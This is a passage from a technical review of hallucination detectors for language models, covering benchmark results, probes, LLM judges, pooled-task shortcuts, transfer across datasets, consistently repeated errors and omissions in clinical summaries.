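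Other long-source tests also rely on injected errors. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) adds them to half of the answers about documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) adds them to human summaries of book chapters averaging about 5,100 tokens, and reports that a small trained classifier did better than LLM-based detectors. That ranking might not hold for natural errors, since fine-tuning worked well on HaluEval but achieved much less on TRIVIA+.

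### Checking in pieces or as a whole

A detector can compare the whole answer with the source or check it sentence by sentence. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compared seven detectors on 6,500 items from existing datasets for entailment, question answering and summarisation. Half of the items are hallucinated. The table gives accuracy for the whole set, for pairs of short sentences and for summaries of government reports.

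| Detector | What it checks | All items | Short sentences | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | each sentence | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck 7B | each sentence | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | each claim | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Lynx 8B | whole answer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | whole answer | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Azure Groundedness | undisclosed | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
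| Vertex AI Grounding | undisclosed | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The two detectors that check each sentence did well on short text and poorly on long summaries. Both caught nearly all of the hallucinated summaries, so MiniCheck's accuracy of 0.51 on summaries of government reports means it must have flagged almost every correct one too. Emery and colleagues suggest that a sentence loses its context when it is checked alone, so a detector may be unable to identify who "she" refers to, for example. Accumulated false alarms would have the same effect, because a long summary has more sentences and one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole summary.

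Lynx and HHEM did well on the long summaries, but the test was easy for a detector that reads the whole text. Emery and colleagues made the false summaries by pairing real summaries with unrelated documents. A detector can spot such a mismatch from the topic alone, so Lynx's accuracy of 0.94 is no evidence that it would find one wrong figure in an otherwise correct summary.

The results are hard to apply to document work for two other reasons. To imitate poor search results, Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages to the source of every correct item but not to the hallucinated ones, which could have caused some of the false alarms. It is also unclear how long the sources were. The team reports an average of 439 tokens per summarisation document, but they split every source into pieces, so that figure may refer to single passages. Azure's detector could not process 304 of the longest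 examples. The team works at Quotient AI, which sells the detector that ranked first.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the judge. *LongNovel* includes a method that divides the summary into short segments, finds the matching part of the book for each, and passes the summary only if every segment passes. With sources of 64,000 tokens, this method raised GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.68 to 0.51. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model and probably did worse because it made more mistakes on single segments.

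Yu and colleagues use both approaches. Their detector splits the answer into claims and checks each one against small overlapping groups of source sentences, then against the whole source. In the free-trial example, one claim is that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days. The evidence is spread over three sentences that never fall in the same group, so the first check finds no support and the second corrects the error. In their tests, most of the improvement came from checking claims against small groups, and the second check helped more on some datasets than others.

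### Newer models as judges

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or 2025. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models", which return a fixed verdict with a probability instead of writing text. They used 2,675 test answers from all three RAGTruth tasks, 943 of them hallucinated. The table compares three of the models they tested with the two that Niu and colleagues tested on almost the same answers in 2024. The precision and F1 of the newer models are calculated from their reported error rates.

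| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted (2024) | 98% | 47% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned (2024) | 81% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol (2026) | 94% | 64% | 76% |
| Jev, a decision model (2026) | 79% | 75% | 77% |
| Perplexity's decision model (2026) | 69% | 92% | 79% |

After two years of progress, untrained judges are only about as good as a small model trained on RAGTruth itself. They are still useful, because most organisations don't have thousands of labelled examples from their own documents. The judges also make different mistakes. Sol wrongly flagged 28.8% of the correct answers, while Perplexity's model wrongly flagged only 3.2% but missed 31.5% of the hallucinated ones. Liu, Xue and colleagues got slightly better results by letting Perplexity's model decide most cases and passing the least certain ones to a second decision model.

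Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for texts of this length. Sol cost about 0.4 cents per answer, and Perplexity's model about a hundredth of that.

Recall was lower when an answer had only one error. Perplexity's model flagged 96% of the answers with three or more marked errors but 57% of those with one, while Sol flagged 91% of the answers with one. Raising Sol's threshold might not remove many of its false alarms. Across all five kinds of hallucination in the study, Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its mistaken ones.

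The wording of the question also affects performance. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's AUROC on RAGTruth-style answers rose from 0.79 to 0.88 when a specific question about faithfulness replaced a general one.

Hallucinations missing from RAGTruth's labels may now be limiting detectors' scores. Yu and colleagues relabelled the test answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated cases as the original annotators had. If a case means a whole answer, the number of hallucinated answers would rise from 943 to about 1,580. The extra 640 would outnumber Sol's roughly 500 false alarms, so many of those alarms could be real errors that the original annotators missed. Perplexity's model would look much worse, because it flagged only about 700 answers and its recall could be at most 44%.

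Using a judge to produce the labels would be cheaper, but it can inflate the scores of detectors that make the same mistakes as the judge. Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with labels from their Claude judge, about a quarter of which were wrong. They then tested the same judge with three worked examples added to its prompt. Its F1 was 0.93 against the judge's labels but 0.69 against the human labels, because the two versions made mostly the same mistakes. Even the fine-tuned Mistral model scored slightly higher against the judge's labels, at 0.71 instead of 0.66. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random instead lowered the judge's score to 0.61.

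Errors in training labels did less damage. When Chen and colleagues trained the Mistral model on noisy labels and tested it on the human labels, its F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, whether the noise came from the judge, dissenting annotators or random flips.

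## Does a detector tuned on one task work on another?

A detector tuned on one task usually does not work on another. Probes trained on RAGTruth did little better than guessing on questions about Wikipedia passages. One reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the task or the subject instead of the error. This raises its score on a benchmark that pools several tasks, because some tasks contain far more errors than others. It does not help when every text comes from the same task. Newer methods transfer better between sets of short questions, but their developers have not tested them on long documents.

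### How ReDeEP works

The clearest evidence concerns ReDeEP (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a detector for answers based on a source. It starts from the idea that a model hallucinates when it relies too little on the source in its prompt and too much on knowledge from its training, and it measures both kinds of reliance inside the model that wrote the answer. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which seems to store much of what the model learned in training.

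To measure use of the source, ReDeEP takes the 10% of source tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight and averages their hidden states. The cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the current answer token is the external context score, E. To measure use of stored knowledge, ReDeEP converts the hidden states before and after a feed-forward network into probabilities for the next token. The distance between the two distributions is the parametric knowledge score, P. The score for each token is

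H = α × ΣP − β × ΣE,

where the sums run over selected networks and heads, and α and β are weights. The answer's score is the average over its tokens. Another version works with chunks of text instead of single tokens.

ReDeEP has no classifier to train, but it requires a choice of heads, networks and weights, which Sun and colleagues made separately for each dataset and model. For the token version on RAGTruth, they used one head and ten networks with LLaMA 2 7B, but three heads and thirty networks with Llama 3 8B. This tuning can fit the method to a dataset much as training would. With LLaMA 2 7B, the AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.73 for the token version and 0.75 for the chunk version.

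### A rule that ignores the answer

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, compared ReDeEP with a rule that ignores what the response says. The rule flags every description of a business, which the models wrote from structured data, and passes every answer to a question and every news summary. Its AUROC for LLaMA 2 7B is 0.71, about the same as semantic entropy probes (0.71) and SAPLMA (0.70). For LLaMA 2 13B, the rule scores 0.81 and the token version of ReDeEP scores 0.82.

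The rule does well because LLaMA 2 7B made errors in most of its descriptions but in only about a third of its other responses. RAGTruth's test set has 150 responses per task from each model, and the paper's error rates give these counts:

| Task | Hallucinated | Correct | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | flags all |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | passes all |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 | passes all |
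| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The rule's recall is 123/226, or 54%, and its false positive rate is 27/224, or 12%. If ties count as half, the AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is

(1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.71.

The rule gives every response within a task the same verdict, so its AUROC on any one task is exactly 0.5. If all three tasks had the same error rate, the rule's recall would equal its false positive rate, and its pooled AUROC would also be 0.5.

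The 226 hallucinated and 224 correct responses make 50,624 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct response, and in only 27% of these are both from the same task. A detector can therefore get a good pooled score mostly by giving higher scores to tasks with more hallucinations. Dubanowska and colleagues calculated the AUROC of ReDeEP's token version for each task separately.

| Model | Business descriptions | Question answering | News summaries | All tasks pooled |
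|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

In every row, the pooled score is higher than the score for any single task. For LLaMA 2 7B, these figures imply that ReDeEP ranked about 80% of the pairs from different tasks correctly, compared with 79% for the rule. ReDeEP ranked only about 55% of the pairs from the same task correctly. Its 0.40 for descriptions is not clearly worse than guessing, because with only 27 correct descriptions the margin of error is about 0.12.

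A probe can easily learn the same shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on LLaMA 2 7B's final hidden state to recognise prompts with structured data, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. A probe trained to find errors on the pooled dataset can improve its fit by using this information.

The shortcut also works for more accurate models. GPT-4 made errors in 28% of its descriptions, 4% of its answers and 8% of its summaries, and the rule's AUROC on these outputs was 0.78. Other benchmarks have similar gaps. *HalluScan* (2026) reports error rates of 2.5% for commonsense questions, 74% for general questions and 93% for scientific ones. HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, also pools several datasets, but most of them have similar error rates, so this shortcut would be of little use there.

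Some detectors do find errors within RAGTruth's tasks. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of a separate model that processes the source, the question and the finished response. With four such models, the pooled AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89. Within tasks, it was 0.86 to 0.88 for descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 for question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries. AUROC fell by only about 0.02 on text from a model that was absent from the probes' training data.

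MiniCheck, run without training on RAGTruth, had an AUROC of 0.66 when tasks were pooled but only 0.49 to 0.61 within individual tasks. Pooling can therefore raise the AUROC of a detector that never learned the shortcut, if its scores happen to be higher for the task with the most errors.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues next tested whether detectors fitted to RAGTruth work on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. They had the models write new answers, and Llama 3 70B labelled each one by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA 2 7B. The random forest combines many decision trees, and the sparse autoencoder is a network that turns hidden states into more interpretable features.

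| Detector | Fitted to and tested on RAGTruth | Fitted to and tested on SQuAD | Fitted to RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | – | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD, did not help. All four trained detectors had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on SQuAD. Three detectors trained on SQuAD did no better on the pooled RAGTruth data, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50.

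Some of these figures may be too low. The sparse autoencoder classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 wherever it flagged every response, which suggests that the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. A detector could then rank answers well and still get 0.5 because its threshold did not suit the new dataset. SAPLMA's results do not have this pattern, though, and its AUROC reached only 0.55.

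The labels changed along with the task. People labelled RAGTruth for faithfulness to the source, whereas the SQuAD labels depend on agreement with a reference answer. ReDeEP's result is weak evidence about transfer because ReDeEP also scored 0.52 in the ordinary SQuAD test.

ReDeEP's settings transferred poorly from RAGTruth to Dolly, another set of source-based responses. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly but 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Using Dolly's settings on RAGTruth lowered the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72, perhaps because many different settings can separate RAGTruth's tasks.

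A detector can do worse when only the subject changes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes classifiers trained on the activity of individual neurons in one of six fields of knowledge and tested on all six. Across five open models, it finds that the neurons linked to hallucination differ between fields. Detectors can also do worse when the answers are longer, as Obeso and colleagues found when they applied probes trained on trivia to long answers.

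Even a sentence's grammar can affect a probe's accuracy. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences. The probe had apparently learned to recognise sentences that were true and contained no negation. The same problem could arise with medical notes, which are full of negations such as "no fever" and "denies chest pain".

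Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a naive rule and a linear probe, and testing it on a different dataset from the one used to tune it. They do not claim that transfer is impossible, and a detector for a narrower kind of error might still transfer.

### Detectors used as they come

A ready-made detector needs no tuning, but its accuracy can still vary greatly between datasets. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six sets of hallucination metrics on four datasets, using 37 language models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The metrics ranged from counts of shared words to GPT-4 as a judge.

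The table shows how well five of them agreed with the datasets' labels. Begin has three subsets of chatbot replies, each based on a passage of background knowledge. Critic is an entailment classifier trained on dialogue. K-BertScore measures the similarity between a reply and the passage, and Q² generates questions from the reply and compares the answers. The ensemble combines several metrics. The first two rows give weighted F1, an average over both classes, and the others give the area under the precision-recall curve.

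| Metric | Begin CMU | Begin TC | Begin WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| K-BertScore | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Q² | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Critic did well on all three parts of Begin but did no better than guessing on HaluEval's dialogues, though the task is nominally the same. The ensemble's scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. GPT-4's scores varied least and had the highest average, at 0.74. Some of the variation comes from the two measures used, since both depend on how common hallucinations are. On two parts of Begin, K-BertScore and another metric flagged every reply. They appeared to agree with better detectors because most of the replies were hallucinated.

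The metrics also agreed poorly with one another. The 37 models wrote answers only for the two datasets missing from the table, so they are less relevant to the comparison with labels than one might expect from their number. Kulkarni and colleagues tested only dialogue and question answering, with no summaries or long documents.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Differences between domains (subjects or types of question) can also lower a detector's AUROC when the domains are pooled. Suppose a detector gives correct multiplication answers a score of 10 and wrong ones 12, and gives correct history answers 20 and wrong ones 22. It separates right from wrong perfectly in each domain. But wrong multiplication answers score lower than correct history answers, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75 if there are equal numbers of each kind of answer.

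*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) found that scores based on the geometry of hidden states and attention detect hallucinations better on some tasks than on others. One of them, the hidden score, measures how widely an answer's hidden states spread out. For the largest errors, its AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on the dates of historical events, 0.53 on counting words, and 0.57 on all three tasks together.

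Their remedy compares each answer with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, calculate the score f for each copy, and take the mean μ and standard deviation s of the six results. The normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / s.

The copies share the question and nearly all of the wording, so most of the domain's effect cancels out. On the smallest errors in the pooled data, the attention score's AUROC rose by 34 points to 0.89, and the hidden score's rose by 40 points to 0.96.

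The three domains in this test were all templated questions with numerical answers, such as "What is 46 × 53?". The test used no real documents, and all the errors were injected. If a wrong answer was off by one of the six amounts, one of the copies contained the right answer, which would make the error easier to detect. The method could be adapted to a drug dose or a date, but there is no obvious set of small changes to make to an invented explanation for a patient's decline.

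### Asking follow-up questions

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, instead continue the conversation after the answer. The model responds to a series of follow-up prompts, which makes 20 turns including the original answer, and SAPLMA gives each turn a score S. SpikeScore is the largest value of

|S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1)|

over the conversation. If three successive turns score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the value is 1.2. If all three score 0.9, it is 0. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so SpikeScore can still work if a new subject makes all of SAPLMA's scores too high. But a model that repeats the same mistake calmly for 20 turns may produce no spike.

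Deng and colleagues trained detectors on one of six datasets, which covered trivia, commonsense questions, reading comprehension and mathematics, and tested them on the other five, which they treated as new domains. SpikeScore's average AUROC was 0.75 to 0.79 across four models, compared with 0.57 to 0.58 for SAPLMA alone and 0.62 to 0.67 for semantic entropy, which needs no training. Each test dataset was scored separately before averaging, so differences in error rate between the datasets could not have raised the averages.

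In another test, Deng and colleagues trained the detector on questions about supplied passages and applied it to TriviaQA and RAGTruth, with the four most relevant passages in the prompt. SpikeScore reached 0.76 to 0.85 on RAGTruth. They do not report results for each RAGTruth task, so it is unclear whether the task shortcut contributed. The sources were retrieved passages, not long documents. Checking each of the 190 claims in a two-page summary this way would take 3,610 follow-up responses.

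### Removing the question

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to remove the subject from the hidden state before training a probe. Their method, QAOD, takes the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and at the end of the answer, h_A. It then subtracts the part of h_A that points in the same direction as h_Q:

v = h_A − ((h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²) × h_Q.

In two dimensions, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 4), the remainder v is (0, 4). QAOD selects the most informative layers and dimensions of v and trains a small neural network on them.

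Yao and colleagues trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested them on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. QAOD's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.78 across four models, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for SAPLMA. Training on BioASQ raised QAOD's score by only about 0.02. A version that also used the question's hidden state did better when trained on BioASQ, scoring 0.81 to 0.86, but scored only 0.65 to 0.74 when trained on the other datasets.

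Another of their experiments suggests that much of this transfer may have little to do with the answer. A detector that used only the question scored 0.71 and 0.73 on BioASQ with two Qwen3 models, while QAOD scored 0.77 and 0.78. The question-only detector must have learned which questions a model is likely to get wrong. BioASQ's many yes-or-no questions may make this easy.

QAOD's tests covered only questions with short answers, and a signal that comes from the question can't separate the claims within one summary.

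## Which errors give a detector little or nothing to detect?

Even a detector that worked equally well on every task would miss errors that leave no signal. When a model repeats an error in every sample, it looks certain, so uncertainty scores and consistency checks tend to miss the error. Probes also detect such errors less reliably than others. An omission leaves no text to score. A wrong link between two real things, such as a drug and the wrong reason for taking it, may contain no wrong name or number. Checking against the source can catch repeated errors and wrong links, and combining detectors helps if they fail on different errors.

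### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, meaning wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude common misconceptions, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that a model makes because its training rewarded them. They argue that these errors have different causes and need separate methods. They also suggest that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds, because semantic entropy did better than a trained classifier that could also detect other kinds, though this evidence comes from 2023 models.

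Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors separately on repeated errors. They counted a wrong answer as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of short questions, TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
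| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because an error that never varies gets close to the lowest possible score.

In a comparison of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many errors that repeated, or slightly more. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will be able to detect a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

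The share of repeated errors also depends on the task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that 39% of hallucinated answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, had a semantic entropy of zero because all their samples fell into one meaning group. On a set of financial summaries, the figure was 99%. A strict test of shared meaning would put most long summaries in separate groups, so the 99% may partly reflect a looser test. With either test, the score would be nearly the same for every summary and so of little use.

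### Associations learned in training

A model may repeat an error because it follows an association that is usually right. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 20,000 artificial biographies. Each contained six facts, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, the person's surname determined each fact; otherwise it was random. At ρ = 0.9, about 90% of the people with a given surname would share a birth city.

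The researchers trained small models on half of the biographies and asked where people were born. Some questions were about people in the training data, and others were about invented people whose names differed only in the middle name, so any answer about them counted as a hallucination. The detectors were perplexity, two entropy scores, an attention score and a linear probe. Some separated the two groups well at ρ = 0, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, further on data that included the biographies. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also became less effective as ρ rose, and larger models did no better.

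At ρ = 0, the model has no basis for guessing an invented person's birthplace, so it spreads its probability over many cities. At ρ = 0.9, the surname makes one city very likely, and the guess looks as certain as a remembered fact. That confidence is reasonable, because the same guess about a real person missing from the training data would be right about nine times in ten. But a confidence score then can't separate facts the model learned from guesses that fit a pattern.

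Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simplified model f that learns labels of +1 and −1. In one region of possible inputs, 99% of the labels are +1, so the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. (A matching region has an average of −0.98.) In the remaining region, the labels are coin flips and average 0. The detector flags an input as a hallucination if

|f(x)| < τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold.

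The proof concerns models that fit every training example and still generalise well. With enough training data, the output of such a model approaches 0.98 or −0.98 throughout the patterned regions, even for inputs outside the training data. Any threshold below 0.98 will therefore miss hallucinations there. A model that only memorised its examples would output values close to zero for everything else, which would make it easy to check but useless on new inputs. The proof covers kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks, and applies only to detectors based on confidence, not to those that check the source.

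For tests on large models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. They couldn't set ρ for these models, so they estimated the strength of an association by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. By the Wikipedia measure, "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong society as with the right one.

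The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. As the overlap rose, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts. This would be harmless if accuracy rose equally, but on the two open models all the detectors did worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than guessing where the overlap was highest. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers could measure only confidence and consistency, so there is less evidence of how much detection suffers on those models.

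Probes have trouble with these errors too. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked its attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. "Chicago" would be an example, because it often appears near Obama's name.

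The best probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on errors that were not associated with the subject, but 0.69 on errors that were. Token probability scored 0.86 and 0.49 on the same two groups. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on learned associations, which it does both when it answers correctly and when it makes an associated error. Only 16% of the errors were associated with the subject, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects. The experiment covered only short completions, so it is unclear how common associated errors are in documents.

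### Matching detectors to errors

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sort errors into four classes and suggest a family of detector for each:

| Class of error | What goes wrong | Suggested detector |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model never learned the fact | Uncertainty score or probe |
| Wrong knowledge | The model learned something false | Source check |
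| Context distraction | The model learned the fact, but a word in the prompt leads it to another answer | Perturbation |
| Unstable inference | The result changes from one attempt to the next | Uncertainty score or probe |

Their own method, perturbation, removes the keyword that most influences the model's choice, then measures how the remaining keywords affect it. In one example, the prompt describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as answers. Stewart is correct, but the model picks Clapton, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the record label. If the first answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often leads the model to the right one. If the first answer was right, the model tends to become undecided. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart.

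Tong and colleagues assigned the classes by testing whether the model could supply the relevant fact in a simpler setting and by sampling six more answers to the original prompt. The next table gives the largest class on each dataset and the best AUROC for each family with Llama 3.1 8B. ScientistQA asks which of two scientists fits a description, GSM8K contains school mathematics, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

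| Dataset | Largest class of error | Perturbation | Probe | Uncertainty or consistency | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA | knowledge deficit, 43% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | wrong knowledge, 48% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | context distraction, 47% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DROP | context distraction, 57% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

No detector family did best on every dataset, but the results only partly support the suggested matches between families and error classes. On TriviaQA, where wrong knowledge was the most common error, perturbation did better than the source check. On GSM8K, perturbation came third even though distraction was the largest class. Tong and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors can build up over many steps instead of coming from one keyword. They measured the detectors on whole datasets, not on each class,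 so the matches remain mostly a hypothesis.

The source check scored 0.99 on ScientistQA, but it had access to the scientists' full profiles, which the other detectors lacked. A document workflow also has a source, though usually a much longer one. Perturbation would be harder to use on documents because it compares two candidate answers, and a sentence in a summary has no obvious second candidate to compare it with.

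### Wrong links and missing facts

Obeso and colleagues describe relational errors, which wrongly connect real entities, as the core limitation of their probes. Suppose a model writes this four-sentence medication summary for a patient leaving hospital:

| Sentence in the summary | What the record states | What could flag the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| She takes metformin 500 mg twice a day for diabetes. | The same | Nothing should |
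| Her course of doxycycline ends on 14 March. | It ends on 12 March | A source check; an uncertainty score or consistency check if the date varies between samples; possibly a probe |
| She takes amitriptyline 10 mg at night for depression. | She takes it for nerve pain | An entailment model or LLM judge |
| Amlodipine replaced ramipril because of ankle swelling. | Ramipril replaced amlodipine | An entailment model or LLM judge; a consistency check if the order varies between samples |

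The record also lists apixaban, which prevents blood clots, but the summary leaves it out.

Amitriptyline is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe in low doses for nerve pain. A model could therefore give depression as the reason for the prescription in every sample, and the uncertainty score would be low. If the patient also has depression, every important word in the sentence appears somewhere in her record, so a similarity score would help little. The last sentence names the right drugs and the right side effect but relates them incorrectly. A legal memo makes the same kind of error when it cites a real case for a point the case did not decide.

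Correcting the second, third and fourth sentences would make every statement in the summary faithful. A perfect hallucination detector would then pass it, although the patient might go home without apixaban. This gap is serious because audits of clinical notes often find more omissions than hallucinations.

LLM judges are bad at finding omissions even when they have the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared accurate notes of medical consultations with copies that contained one error. They measured how often each of eight versions of a judge scored the flawed copy lower, counting ties as half. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission; guessing would give 0.50. Asking the judge to check for completeness helped only a little.

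Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each appeared in the note. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact ones. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Both had trouble when the note still mentioned the missing fact in another section.

A full patient record contains far more facts than a summary should include, so the detector also has to decide which ones matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the record clinicians would cover in their summaries. An LLM judge then checks whether a new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed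 an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences. A system trained this way may still miss facts that clinicians tend to leave out.

### Combining detectors

Because detectors fail on different errors, combining them could raise recall. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of false claims and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. If a system flags a claim whenever either detector does, and their mistakes are independent, then

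recall = 1 − 0.3² = 91%

false positive rate = 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

If both detectors miss the same 30% of false claims, recall stays at 70%. The false positive rate could still rise to 19%, because the detectors may wrongly flag different true claims.

The evidence for combining different kinds of detector is fairly good. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of their probe and LettuceDetect, a token-level classifier, on RAGTruth. The probe alone had an AUROC of 0.894 and LettuceDetect 0.864, but together they reached 0.924. The probe was much better on news summaries (0.84 versus 0.75), while LettuceDetect was slightly better on business descriptions. Tong and colleagues combined perturbation with SelfCheckGPT, which raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT alone to 0.82 but gave no improvement on ScientistQA.

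Token probabilities can help when semantic entropy is zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* looked only at answers whose samples all had the same meaning. On six of seven datasets, hallucinated answers had higher median token uncertainty than correct ones. But on those six, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. A score unrelated to correctness would put about 50% below that median, so the benefit ranged from substantial to none, depending on the dataset.

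A second model can also help detect repeated errors. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the answer and combined a probe on its hidden states with the original probe. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Some of the gain came from using a stronger model, since the best weighting ignored the original probe when the second model was Qwen2.5 72B. But a small Llama model also helped. Its probe scored 0.81 and the original 0.83, and together they scored 0.85.

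Combining several LLM judges may achieve less. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three groups of judges from different model families. The groups gave more stable results than single judges, but none beat the best single judge on any measure, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Adding judges with the same prompt would not catch the omission of apixaban either. That takes a separate check of whether each medicine in the record appears in the summary.

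## What has been measured in clinical documents?

Few studies have compared hallucination detectors with clinicians on clinical text, and their results range from good to little better than chance. VeriFact agreed with a consensus of clinicians on 89% of the claims in model-written hospital summaries. Six LLM judges agreed poorly with radiologists on which summaries contained a hallucination. Detectors raise false alarms when a note states something a clinician would reasonably infer, and clinicians often disagree about which claims are unsupported. Most detectors don't check for omissions, although clinicians who checked 450 consultation notes found more than three serious omissions for every serious hallucination.

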